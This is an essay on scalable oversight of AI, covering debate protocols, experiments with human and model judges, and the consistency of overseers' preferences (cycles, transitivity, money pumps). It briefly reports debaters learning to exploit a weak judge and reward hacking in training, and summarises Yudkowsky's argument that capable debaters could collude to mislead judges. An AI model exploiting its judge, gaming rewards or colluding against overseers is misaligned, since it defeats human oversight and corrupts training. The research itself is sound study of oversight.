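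In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Bob no longer has to find the false step. Suppose he gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't pick an estimate she expects to be wrong. Yet together, the 0.1% chances of error leave the conclusion with little or no support.

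An honest Alice with 1,000 sound steps would get the same response. Each of Bob's estimates would now be too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, so correcting one would gain her little. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. A conclusion supported by ten separate lines of evidence, any seven of which would be enough, could qualify, but a long chain of necessary steps does not. If a question has a stable argument that Alice can find, an honest debater needs only about as much computation as the opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes this as progress on obfuscated arguments, but it is unknown how many real questions have stable arguments.

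### Debates with human judges

Many experiments give the debaters information that the judge cannot see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. The human debaters could read the story, while the judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

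Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again using stories hidden from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, as one would expect if true answers are easier to defend.

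These judges lacked a text, and a quotation from it could settle the question. An overseer with a long mathematical paper has the whole text but lacks the expertise to assess it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges were non-experts, and the researchers hid no text from them. About half began with a false general belief about the subject.

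The five groups had 507 people in total, roughly 100 in each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. The two groups finished only nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size. The experiment gives decent evidence that debate can correct false beliefs. But even the judges who read a debate were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they would supply very noisy training data.

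Carro and colleagues also found two ways to get better data from the same judges. Across the debate and deliberation groups combined, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Keeping only those verdicts would discard over 70% of them. Developers can also combine several judges. Confidence-weighted voting raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

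In another condition, people read a debate on one question and answered a related one, for example about a different event in the history of supersonic aircraft. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the uncertainty allows a difference between the two groups of more than 13 percentage points in either direction.

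### Models as judges

Replacing human judges with weaker models would make debate much cheaper. This worked in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one, but those judges could not read the story the questions were about. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and science questions with no text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when some text was hidden from the judge, but results were mixed otherwise.

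Newer models have not changed this picture. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models, with these results when the researchers planted no beliefs in them beforehand:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
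| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their answers and could still lead them to abandon correct ones. Carro and colleagues cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that, without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying the answers.

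When all three judges on a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and discussed a debate, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. With three different models, the rates were 18.7% for right answers and 25.8% for wrong ones. This supports using mixed panels, since copies of a model share their blind spots. The result for identical judges also counts against the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, although the researchers had planted the beliefs that the judges held.

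All of these debaters were prompted to argue. Using debate for oversight would also involve training them, and Carro and colleagues summarise the first results. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models in mathematics through debates judged by a weaker model. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its reward without doing the task well.

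### When help makes overseers worse

An overseer who always agrees with an AI assistant adds nothing to the assistant's judgment. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025) looked for combinations of people and AI that check the factual claims in AI-written answers better than either does alone.

One method used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating otherwise. This did better than either alone. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 claims and right about 760 of those. It is right about only 120 of the other 200, while people would be right about 150. The AI alone would score 88%, and the combination 91%.

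The researchers also gave people an AI assistant, which raised their accuracy further, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. In the illustration, people who adopted the AI's verdicts on the 200 doubtful claims would get 120 right instead of 150, and the combination of people and AI would be no better than the AI alone.

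A critique is an explanation that includes a verdict, so it carries the same risk as other explanations. A debate presents two opposing verdicts, so the overseer at least can't agree with both. The DeepMind result suggests either method would work better if the models had to present evidence the overseer can inspect, as the debaters did when they quoted from the hidden stories.

### From debated verdicts to a utility function

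Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, so they measure whether the judge learns a fact. Training on human judgment also requires verdicts that are consistent enough to be combined into a score.

Better-informed verdicts can still form a cycle. Suppose an overseer compares three reports, and the debaters bring up these qualities, each scored from 1 to 3.

| Report | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
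|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An overseer who favors whichever report wins on more points will prefer A to B on accuracy and clarity, B to C on accuracy and brevity, and C to A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them, even though every statement in the debates was true. An overseer who added up the scores would find the reports equally good. Debate presents a comparison as a list of points, though it does not require the overseer to decide by counting them.

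The experiments can't show how often this happens, because each person in the main study by Carro and colleagues judged only one debate and so couldn't give contradictory verdicts. To find cycles, researchers would need the same overseer to judge debates on A against B, B against C, and C against A.

Like any plain comparison, a debate over which output is better also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Developers could instead have the systems debate a claim about a number, such as whether a report deserves at least 7 out of 10, or whether a 90% chance of getting output A is better than getting output B for certain. Scoring each output separately would rule out cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. But the scores would mean little unless the overseer applied the same standard in every debate.

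### When the dispute is about value

Disputes over outputs usually mix facts and values, and debate can help separate them. In the holiday example, the passport is a question of fact. Once the debaters have settled it, they may still disagree about whether the user would rather see glaciers or lie on a beach. The debaters may be better than the user at predicting the answer, but the user's preference determines which answer is right.

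The complexity result assumes that the last small point has an answer and that the judge gets it right. For questions of value, this holds only if the overseer has a settled preference. The mathematician doesn't have one, because she cannot choose between a correct proof that nobody can follow and a clear proof of a weaker result. Debaters could tell her that nobody will be able to build on the first proof, or that the stronger result settles three other problems. She might then form a preference that she would stand by, or she might side with whichever argument she heard last, in which case training would reward the systems for exploiting that tendency.

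Carro and colleagues found in earlier work with subjective questions that judges can favour the debater who speaks second, so in a later study they had both debaters write at the same time.

Developers could check for such effects by repeating the debate with the order swapped or with different debaters. If the overseer's verdict stays the same, it probably reflects something the overseer cares about, but if it keeps changing, the overseer probably has no preference on the question. For disputes about value, then, debate seems more useful for finding out which facts matter to the overseer than for settling whatever disagreement remains once the facts are clear.

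### Yudkowsky and Irving on stronger systems

In August 2026 Irving discussed scalable oversight on stage with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI systems far more capable than people would probably destroy humanity. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by stating beliefs that each expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the task of making such systems safe, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

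Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't work out the consequences of a plan from a system that understands the world much better than they do, so they can't safely approve it. In his view, setting systems against each other won't help for long, because sufficiently capable systems could reason about each other well enough to cooperate. If both debaters valued some other goal more than winning, they could mislead the judge together.

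In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Hilton, Irving and colleagues argue that debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a system for the right things, if three further conditions hold. Researchers would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, so that a system cannot hold back its best arguments without losing reward.

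The experiments provide the most evidence about human input, and their results are discouraging when judges do not know the subject. Prover–estimator debate partly addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is harder to test whether debaters would cooperate with each other, because current experiments assign each model a side and give it little incentive to do anything but argue for that side.

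## How consistent the judgments are

A utility function can represent an overseer's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Overseers sometimes contradict themselves and one another, and there are four main ways to measure how often.

| Measure | How to check it | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with oneself | Ask one overseer the same question twice | Slips, or an unsettled preference |
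| Agreement between overseers | Ask two overseers the same question | Slips, different information or different values |
| Agreement between formats | Ask for ratings and comparisons of the same outputs | The form of the question affects the answer |
| Freedom from cycles | Ask one overseer to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C | Slips, or preferences that no score can represent |

Judgments can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another. Two overseers with opposite rankings disagree on every comparison, even though each has a utility function. An overseer who compares three reports in pairs and prefers whichever is better on more criteria may give the same answers each time, but those answers can still form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Ratings never form a cycle because they are already numbers, so they can hide one that comparisons would reveal.

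### Cycles from slips alone

Suppose an overseer ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer to any comparison with probability e, independently of the others. The three answers form a cycle if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The chance of one or the other is

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

An overseer who has a consistent ranking but makes a mistake in 10% of pairwise comparisons will produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in 9% of triples. An overseer who guesses at random will produce one in 25% of them.

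Asking an overseer the same questions twice shows how many cycles to expect from slips. If each answer has probability e of being a slip, the overseer reverses an earlier answer when exactly one of the two is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). The chance of a cycle is half that. An overseer who reverses 18% of their answers should therefore produce cycles in about 9% of triples, or fewer if they slip less often when comparing A with C, the two outputs furthest apart. A much higher rate would suggest that slips don't explain all the cycles.

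With many repetitions, researchers can work with probabilities instead of single answers. Suppose the overseer chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong condition, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Any model in which the overseer perceives the outputs' scores with independent random errors drawn from the same distribution also implies it. Under such a model, violations can appear by chance in a small sample, but they become less likely as the overseer gives more answers.

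### A cycle that scores cannot express

Suppose an overseer compares each pair of outputs A, B and C equally often, and prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

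The model ranks A first because A wins 55% of its comparisons overall, against 50% for B and 45% for C. It therefore wrongly predicts that the overseer prefers A to C in a direct comparison. The scores are also so close together that the overseer seems almost indifferent, even though they have clear preferences about every pair.

A pattern like this could be luck in a small sample. If an overseer had no preference between A and C, they would still choose C at least 6 times in 38% of samples of 10 judgments. In samples of 300 judgments, they would choose C at least 180 times only about 0.03% of the time.

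*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method for measuring how much of a set of comparisons a score can express. It splits the comparisons into a part that comes from differences between scores and a cyclic part that scores cannot express. We can apply it here to the log-odds.

If scores fully explained the log-odds, they would add up to zero going from A to B to C and back to A, because the last step would undo the first two. The actual total is 0.847 + 0.847 + 0.405, or about 2.10. Dividing this total equally among the three steps gives the circular part.

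| Step | Log-odds | Score part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 |

Scores of 0.147, 0 and −0.147 produce the middle column. They differ slightly from the Bradley–Terry scores because this method minimises squared error. The squared entries in the circular part add up to 1.47 and those in the score part to 0.13, so the circular part makes up about 92% of the total. It makes up only 11% in the earlier example where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C by 200 to 100 each.

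The same split works for more outputs. If the circular part consists mostly of cycles among three outputs, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the order of outputs ranked far apart, but not of close neighbours. For example, gourmets might have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second three foods to the first three. They also warn that the circular part need not be noise, since even one person can produce cycles by judging on several criteria.

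### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky described a reasonable rule that leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose an overseer cares most about accuracy but considers the scores for it unreliable, so when two reports' accuracy scores differ by 3 points or less, the overseer picks the clearer report. Report A scores 90 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, B scores 92 and 2, and C scores 94 and 1. The overseer prefers A to B and B to C for their clarity, but C to A for its accuracy.

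Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles to test whether people behave like this. The gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, and each step raised the chance of winning slightly and cut the prize by 25 cents. A spinner showed the chances without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers fitted the predicted pattern. Over five weeks, each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times.

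Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose the higher payoff in 75–85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Another said he went by payoff when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

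Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce cycles reliably, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common they are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart and eight when the payoffs were closer together.

### Changing one's mind without going in circles

The cycle could also arise because the overseer's ranking varies. An overseer might rank the outputs A, B, C 40% of the time, B, C, A 30% of the time and C, A, B 30% of the time, perhaps depending on what they need the report for. They would then prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%, as in the example, although none of these rankings is cyclic.

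Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that researchers had often mistaken this kind of variation for intransitivity. They tested whether people's choices could come from a mixture of rankings. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The cyclic reports reach this limit of 2 exactly. Other data can exceed it even when the majority choices form a consistent ranking. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. The majority choices give the ranking A, B, C, but C is chosen over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. For a mixture of rankings to produce the first two rates, A would have to be chosen over C at least 80% of the time.

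Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 sets of choices, each pooled across a group of people. Twelve sets fell outside the limits. Only four did so significantly, which is no more than one would expect from false alarms at the 5% level. They give this result limited weight because some studies let people revise earlier choices, so the answers may not have been independent. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis in which only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

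For the student with the 85% reversal, the first, third and fifth gambles give a sum of 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, this is less than one standard error above the limit. Tversky's percentages are therefore weaker evidence of cycles than they look. But a sum within the limit does not rule out cycles, because people whose preferences are sometimes cyclic can also produce such a sum.

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people draw a new ranking from the mixture for each choice, as Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a comment on their paper. If the overseer of the three reports did this, about 33% of sessions would contain a cycle, whereas none would if the overseer kept the same ranking throughout each session. Asking about all three pairs in one session, and repeating this in other sessions, would help distinguish these two cases.

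Later studies of human choices have had mixed results. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, cites three studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noise. People can probably have cyclic preferences over carefully chosen options, but these experiments didn't measure how often overseers have them over ordinary reports.

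### Agreement about AI-built websites

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on outputs that take some effort to judge. Two experts tried out pairs of websites that AI models had built for the same request.

| Comparison | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the original users | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| The two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
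| The two experts, human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

When the experts judged without a rubric, they rarely favoured opposite websites. Most of their disagreements involved ties, where one expert preferred a website and the other had no preference. Agreement rates that exclude ties can therefore hide a lot of uncertainty about whether a preference exists at all. The users disagreed with the experts more often, perhaps because they wanted different things from the websites or had checked them less carefully.

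The rubric greatly increased agreement, though the test with it used 50 pairs and the test without it used 100. But both experts relied on the rubric to decide what to look for, so if it had left out security, they might both have preferred an unsafe website.

If all disagreement came from independent, equally common slips, the experts' 91.3% agreement would imply cycles in about 4% of triples. This can't be checked with the websites, because each request has only two, and a cycle needs at least three. The websites also don't show whether the experts disagreed because of slips or because of differences in taste, which lower agreement without creating cycles in either expert's preferences.

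Li and colleagues also tested how the form of the question affects AI judges. Seventeen models from 2024 and 2025 judged pairs of websites both by comparing them directly and by scoring each one alone, with the higher score counting as the preference. Every model matched the experts' labels more often when comparing directly, by 5 to 16 percentage points, so the two formats must have led to different verdicts on at least that share of the pairs. GPT-4.1, for example, matched the labels 70.3% of the time with comparisons and 60.9% with separate scores. This fits the argument that comparing outputs side by side cancels some errors, though it does not show that human overseers would gain as much.

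### Cycles among AI judges

Developers often use AI models as overseers because the models can make thousands of comparisons cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two models to judge responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. For each instruction, each judge compared responses from three chatbots two at a time, seeing each pair in both orders.

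GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three chatbots it judged. Cycles were most common when the chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. It changed at least one verdict on over 96% of instructions when the responses swapped places.

GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where swapping the responses changed none of its verdicts, so the order of the responses was not the only cause. Averaging over both orders produced fewer cycles than choosing an order at random. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of cycles. Allowing ties also led to more cycles.

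The cycles among 20 chatbots disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged win rates over all instructions, but ranking the chatbots by their win rate against a single opponent still gave different results for different opponents. Averaging may be good enough for a leaderboard, but a reward model has to score individual responses, so the cycles hidden by averaging are still a problem for it.

Both judges are several generations old, and newer models may well be more consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models had more confident preferences and fewer cycles. For the largest, the chance of a cycle among three events was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the larger a model is, the better a utility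 function describes its preferences.

### Evidence for more than one ordering

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which the public chose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four different prompts.

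For each task, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate, then measured how far the choices in each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. To see how large a shortfall chance could produce, they simulated 1,000 sets of choices from a fitted curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows. Almost every model's real choices fell short by significantly more than the simulated ones. The result also held when they analysed each prompt and order separately.

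In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Some violations of transitivity came from confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B usually ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities by population, but sometimes ranked it third. About 14% of triples with Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 6%.

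Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and a chance that the model picks at random. The mixtures generally predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

The findings of Mazeika and colleagues and of Chawla and colleagues are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, but preferences without cycles can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. This happens, for example, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 70% of the time.

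They also treated noise differently. The test by Chawla and colleagues assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues gave each event its own average utility μ and its own spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. C might be a report on an unfamiliar subject, which the overseer finds hard to place. A then beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% and A beats C 74%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92% for A over C, even though the average utilities give a single clear ranking.

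Unequal noise could also explain a result that mixtures cannot. The Moral Machine choices of one model, Gemma 4 31B, failed the test for a single ordering with equal noise, even though the mixture fitted to them contained only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures may partly reflect noise that is correlated across comparisons. Their evidence against equal, independent noise is therefore stronger than their evidence that the models have several sets of preferences.

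The studies also used different items and models. The 500 events probably included many easy choices, while the Moral Machine often asks about people who differ in only a few respects. Chawla and colleagues tested models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models. Large numbers of comparisons also make tiny deviations detectable. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical excess shortfall was about 0.02 percentage points, which would hardly matter for training. The largest typical excess, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, was about 9 percentage points.

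Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of orderings to the public's answers in the Moral Machine. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, broadly favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% went to a third ordering that resembled neither the first nor the choices of Gemma 4 31B. These orderings may belong to different people, or to the same people on different occasions, and we cannot tell which from the pooled answers.

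## Whether inconsistent judgments should be corrected

If an overseer prefers report A to B, B to C and C to A, any score fitted to these judgments will contradict at least one of them, even if nobody intends it to. Developers can let the fitting process determine which judgments are contradicted, or they can try to correct the judgments deliberately. The usual argument for correction is that someone with cyclic preferences can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start.

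### The money pump

Suppose the overseer owns report A, and a seller offers swaps for a fee of $1 each.

1. The overseer prefers C to A, so they pay $1 to swap A for C.
2. They prefer B to C, so they pay $1 to swap C for B.
3. They prefer A to B, so they pay $1 to swap B for A.

After three $1 trades, the overseer has A again and is $3 poorer, and the seller can start over. If a preference is too weak to be worth $1, the seller can charge less. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational because they lead people to pay knowingly for something they could have kept for free. A developer who always switches to whichever version of a system the overseer prefers could likewise keep returning to the same versions, paying for a training run each time.

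An overseer who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this loss. They can predict that they would accept the last swap, so taking B would mean ending up with A after paying $3. They would rather stop at C, having paid $1 for a report they prefer to A.

Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on people who plan ahead. The seller first offers to go away for $1. If the overseer refuses, the seller offers to swap the overseer's A for B at no charge, and if they refuse again, the seller offers to swap it for C. The overseer reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer, since they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with B. They would rather keep A, so they pay, although refusing every offer would have left them with A for free. A longer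 series of offers can raise the loss to over a million dollars.

Older pumps of this kind relied on the assumption that people would keep trusting their own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible. The pump with the upfront payment doesn't need it, because the overseer pays at once and has no further choices to make.

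A forum question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, raises a different objection, that people who remember their plans can decide at the start to keep A and then refuse every offer. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still available matter to a choice. At the last offer, the overseer prefers C to A, and Gustafsson sees no reason why an earlier plan should stop them from taking C. If the overseer comes to prefer A in order to keep to the plan, their preferences are no longer cyclic, and the argument has succeeded.

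That dispute matters less for training than for philosophy. Overseers usually judge one pair at a time, so their answers would not reveal a plan that protects them from sellers. Gustafsson also says his argument is not meant to show that cycles are likely to do harm. Developers can use it as a reason to suspect that something is wrong with a cyclic set of judgments, but not to estimate how much harm would come from ignoring the problem.

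### Missing preferences are harder to exploit

The argument is weaker against incomplete preferences. The mathematician cannot choose between a strong but unreadable proof and a clear but weaker one, and adding a typo to the strong proof doesn't settle the choice. She might swap the strong proof for the clear one, then swap the clear one for the strong proof with the typo, and end up with something worse than she started with. But she doesn't have to make the second swap, so the seller can't rely on it.

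Gustafsson constructs a pump that forces the loss, but it needs more assumptions. One is that if a small flaw in the strong proof leaves her undecided, some small flaw in the clear proof must too. Another is that she should avoid any choice after which later choices she has no reason to reject could leave her with something worse than she could have had.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Elliott Thornley's reply that the mathematician can refuse any offer worse than something she has already turned down. Having given up the strong proof, she would refuse the version with the typo and keep the clear one. Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because the strong proof is no longer available when she makes the second choice. But following the rule never requires her to choose something she likes less, whereas the overseer with cyclic preferences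 has to turn down a report they prefer. Missing preferences therefore seem to need correcting less than cycles do.

### Asking the overseer to revise

The most direct correction is to show the overseer the three conflicting answers and ask which one they would change. The money pump doesn't help them choose, because reversing any one of the answers produces a consistent ranking. Reversing "C over A" gives A, B, C; reversing "A over B" gives B, C, A; and reversing "B over C" gives C, A, B. Each ranking puts a different report first.

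If the cycle came from a mistake, the overseer may well find it on a second look. Suppose an overseer has a consistent ranking of three outputs but gets each pairwise comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. In 90% of the resulting cycles, only one of the three comparisons is wrong.

An overseer's judgments can be inconsistent even when none of them is a mistake. For example, an overseer who picks the clearer of two reports unless their accuracy differs widely can produce a cycle of preferences and mean every answer. To remove the cycle, the overseer has to make a new decision about how to balance accuracy and clarity.

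Timing can also be a problem. When Richard Möhn proposed a project on overseers whose rewards are inconsistent, a forum commenter suggested flagging the cycle and asking the overseer to resolve it. Möhn replied that the system may already have learned from the earlier rewards. Suppose an overseer has rewarded long reports for weeks, then sees a short one that covers everything and realises that this is what they wanted all along. The earlier rewards then need revising. Developers could store every action, reward and intermediate version of the system, then go back and repeat the training with new rewards, but Möhn thought this would be difficult with models as large as today's.

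His objection is strongest when the overseer rewards the system during training. Developers who first fit a reward model to stored comparisons can change a label and refit before the main training starts. But this only fixes conflicts already in the data, and the system may later produce kinds of output that the overseer has never compared. Looking for conflicts also takes many comparisons. To check every set of three among 100 reports, the overseer would have to compare all 4,950 pairs.

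### Letting the fit overrule the odd answer

Developers can also leave the conflict in the data and fit a utility function anyway. Jan Kirchner tried this on a toy problem. He trained a small neural network on comparisons between items in a known order, using the loss developers use for reward models. After 20,000 training steps, the network matched the comparisons almost perfectly, and its scores rose by roughly equal amounts from one item to the next. The network still recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random.

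Kirchner then made the preferences run in a loop in one part of the order. The network still approximated the order reasonably well, but it gave items near the loop scores that were closer together. He suggested that this could be useful, because items that people often confuse may be almost equally good. That seems plausible when the loop comes from confusion, but not when the overseer has a clear preference about every pair in it.

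A fit can also misrepresent answers that were not part of the problem. Suppose an overseer compares every pair of five reports once. Nine of the ten answers agree with the ranking A, B, C, D, E, but in the tenth the overseer prefers E to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are as follows.

| Report | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.01 |
| B | 3 | 1.01 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −1.01 |
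| E | 1 | −1.01 |

These scores give E only a 12% chance of beating A, which effectively reverses the overseer's odd answer that E is better. But they also tie A with B and D with E, although the overseer preferred one output in each pair. If the overseer had reconsidered and reversed the odd answer, the scores could have matched all nine other answers.

The odd answer might even be the best of the ten. If the overseer had run the tests only when comparing A with E, that answer would be better informed than the other nine. The fit would not account for this unless developers gave that answer more weight.

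### Building a utility function from partial preferences

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for combining a person's contradictory preferences into one utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), AI would do most of the inference of preferences, while people would supply the assumptions and the rules for combining them.

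The agenda starts from partial preferences, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor", which compare situations in one respect and hold everything else fixed. An overseer might prefer a shorter report if the content is the same, and a more accurate one if the length is the same. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects its strength. The procedure extends the preferences to situations the person has not considered, puts them on a common scale and combines them according to their weights. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, can raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

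Armstrong's first rule for combining preferences was to normalise and add. If someone prefers A to B with a weight of 1, A gains half a point and B loses half a point, and each option's points are added up across all the preferences. He showed that this rule can fail to reflect a preference even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. A and B both score 1, although the person prefers A to B.

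| Output | Normalise and add | Armstrong's revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
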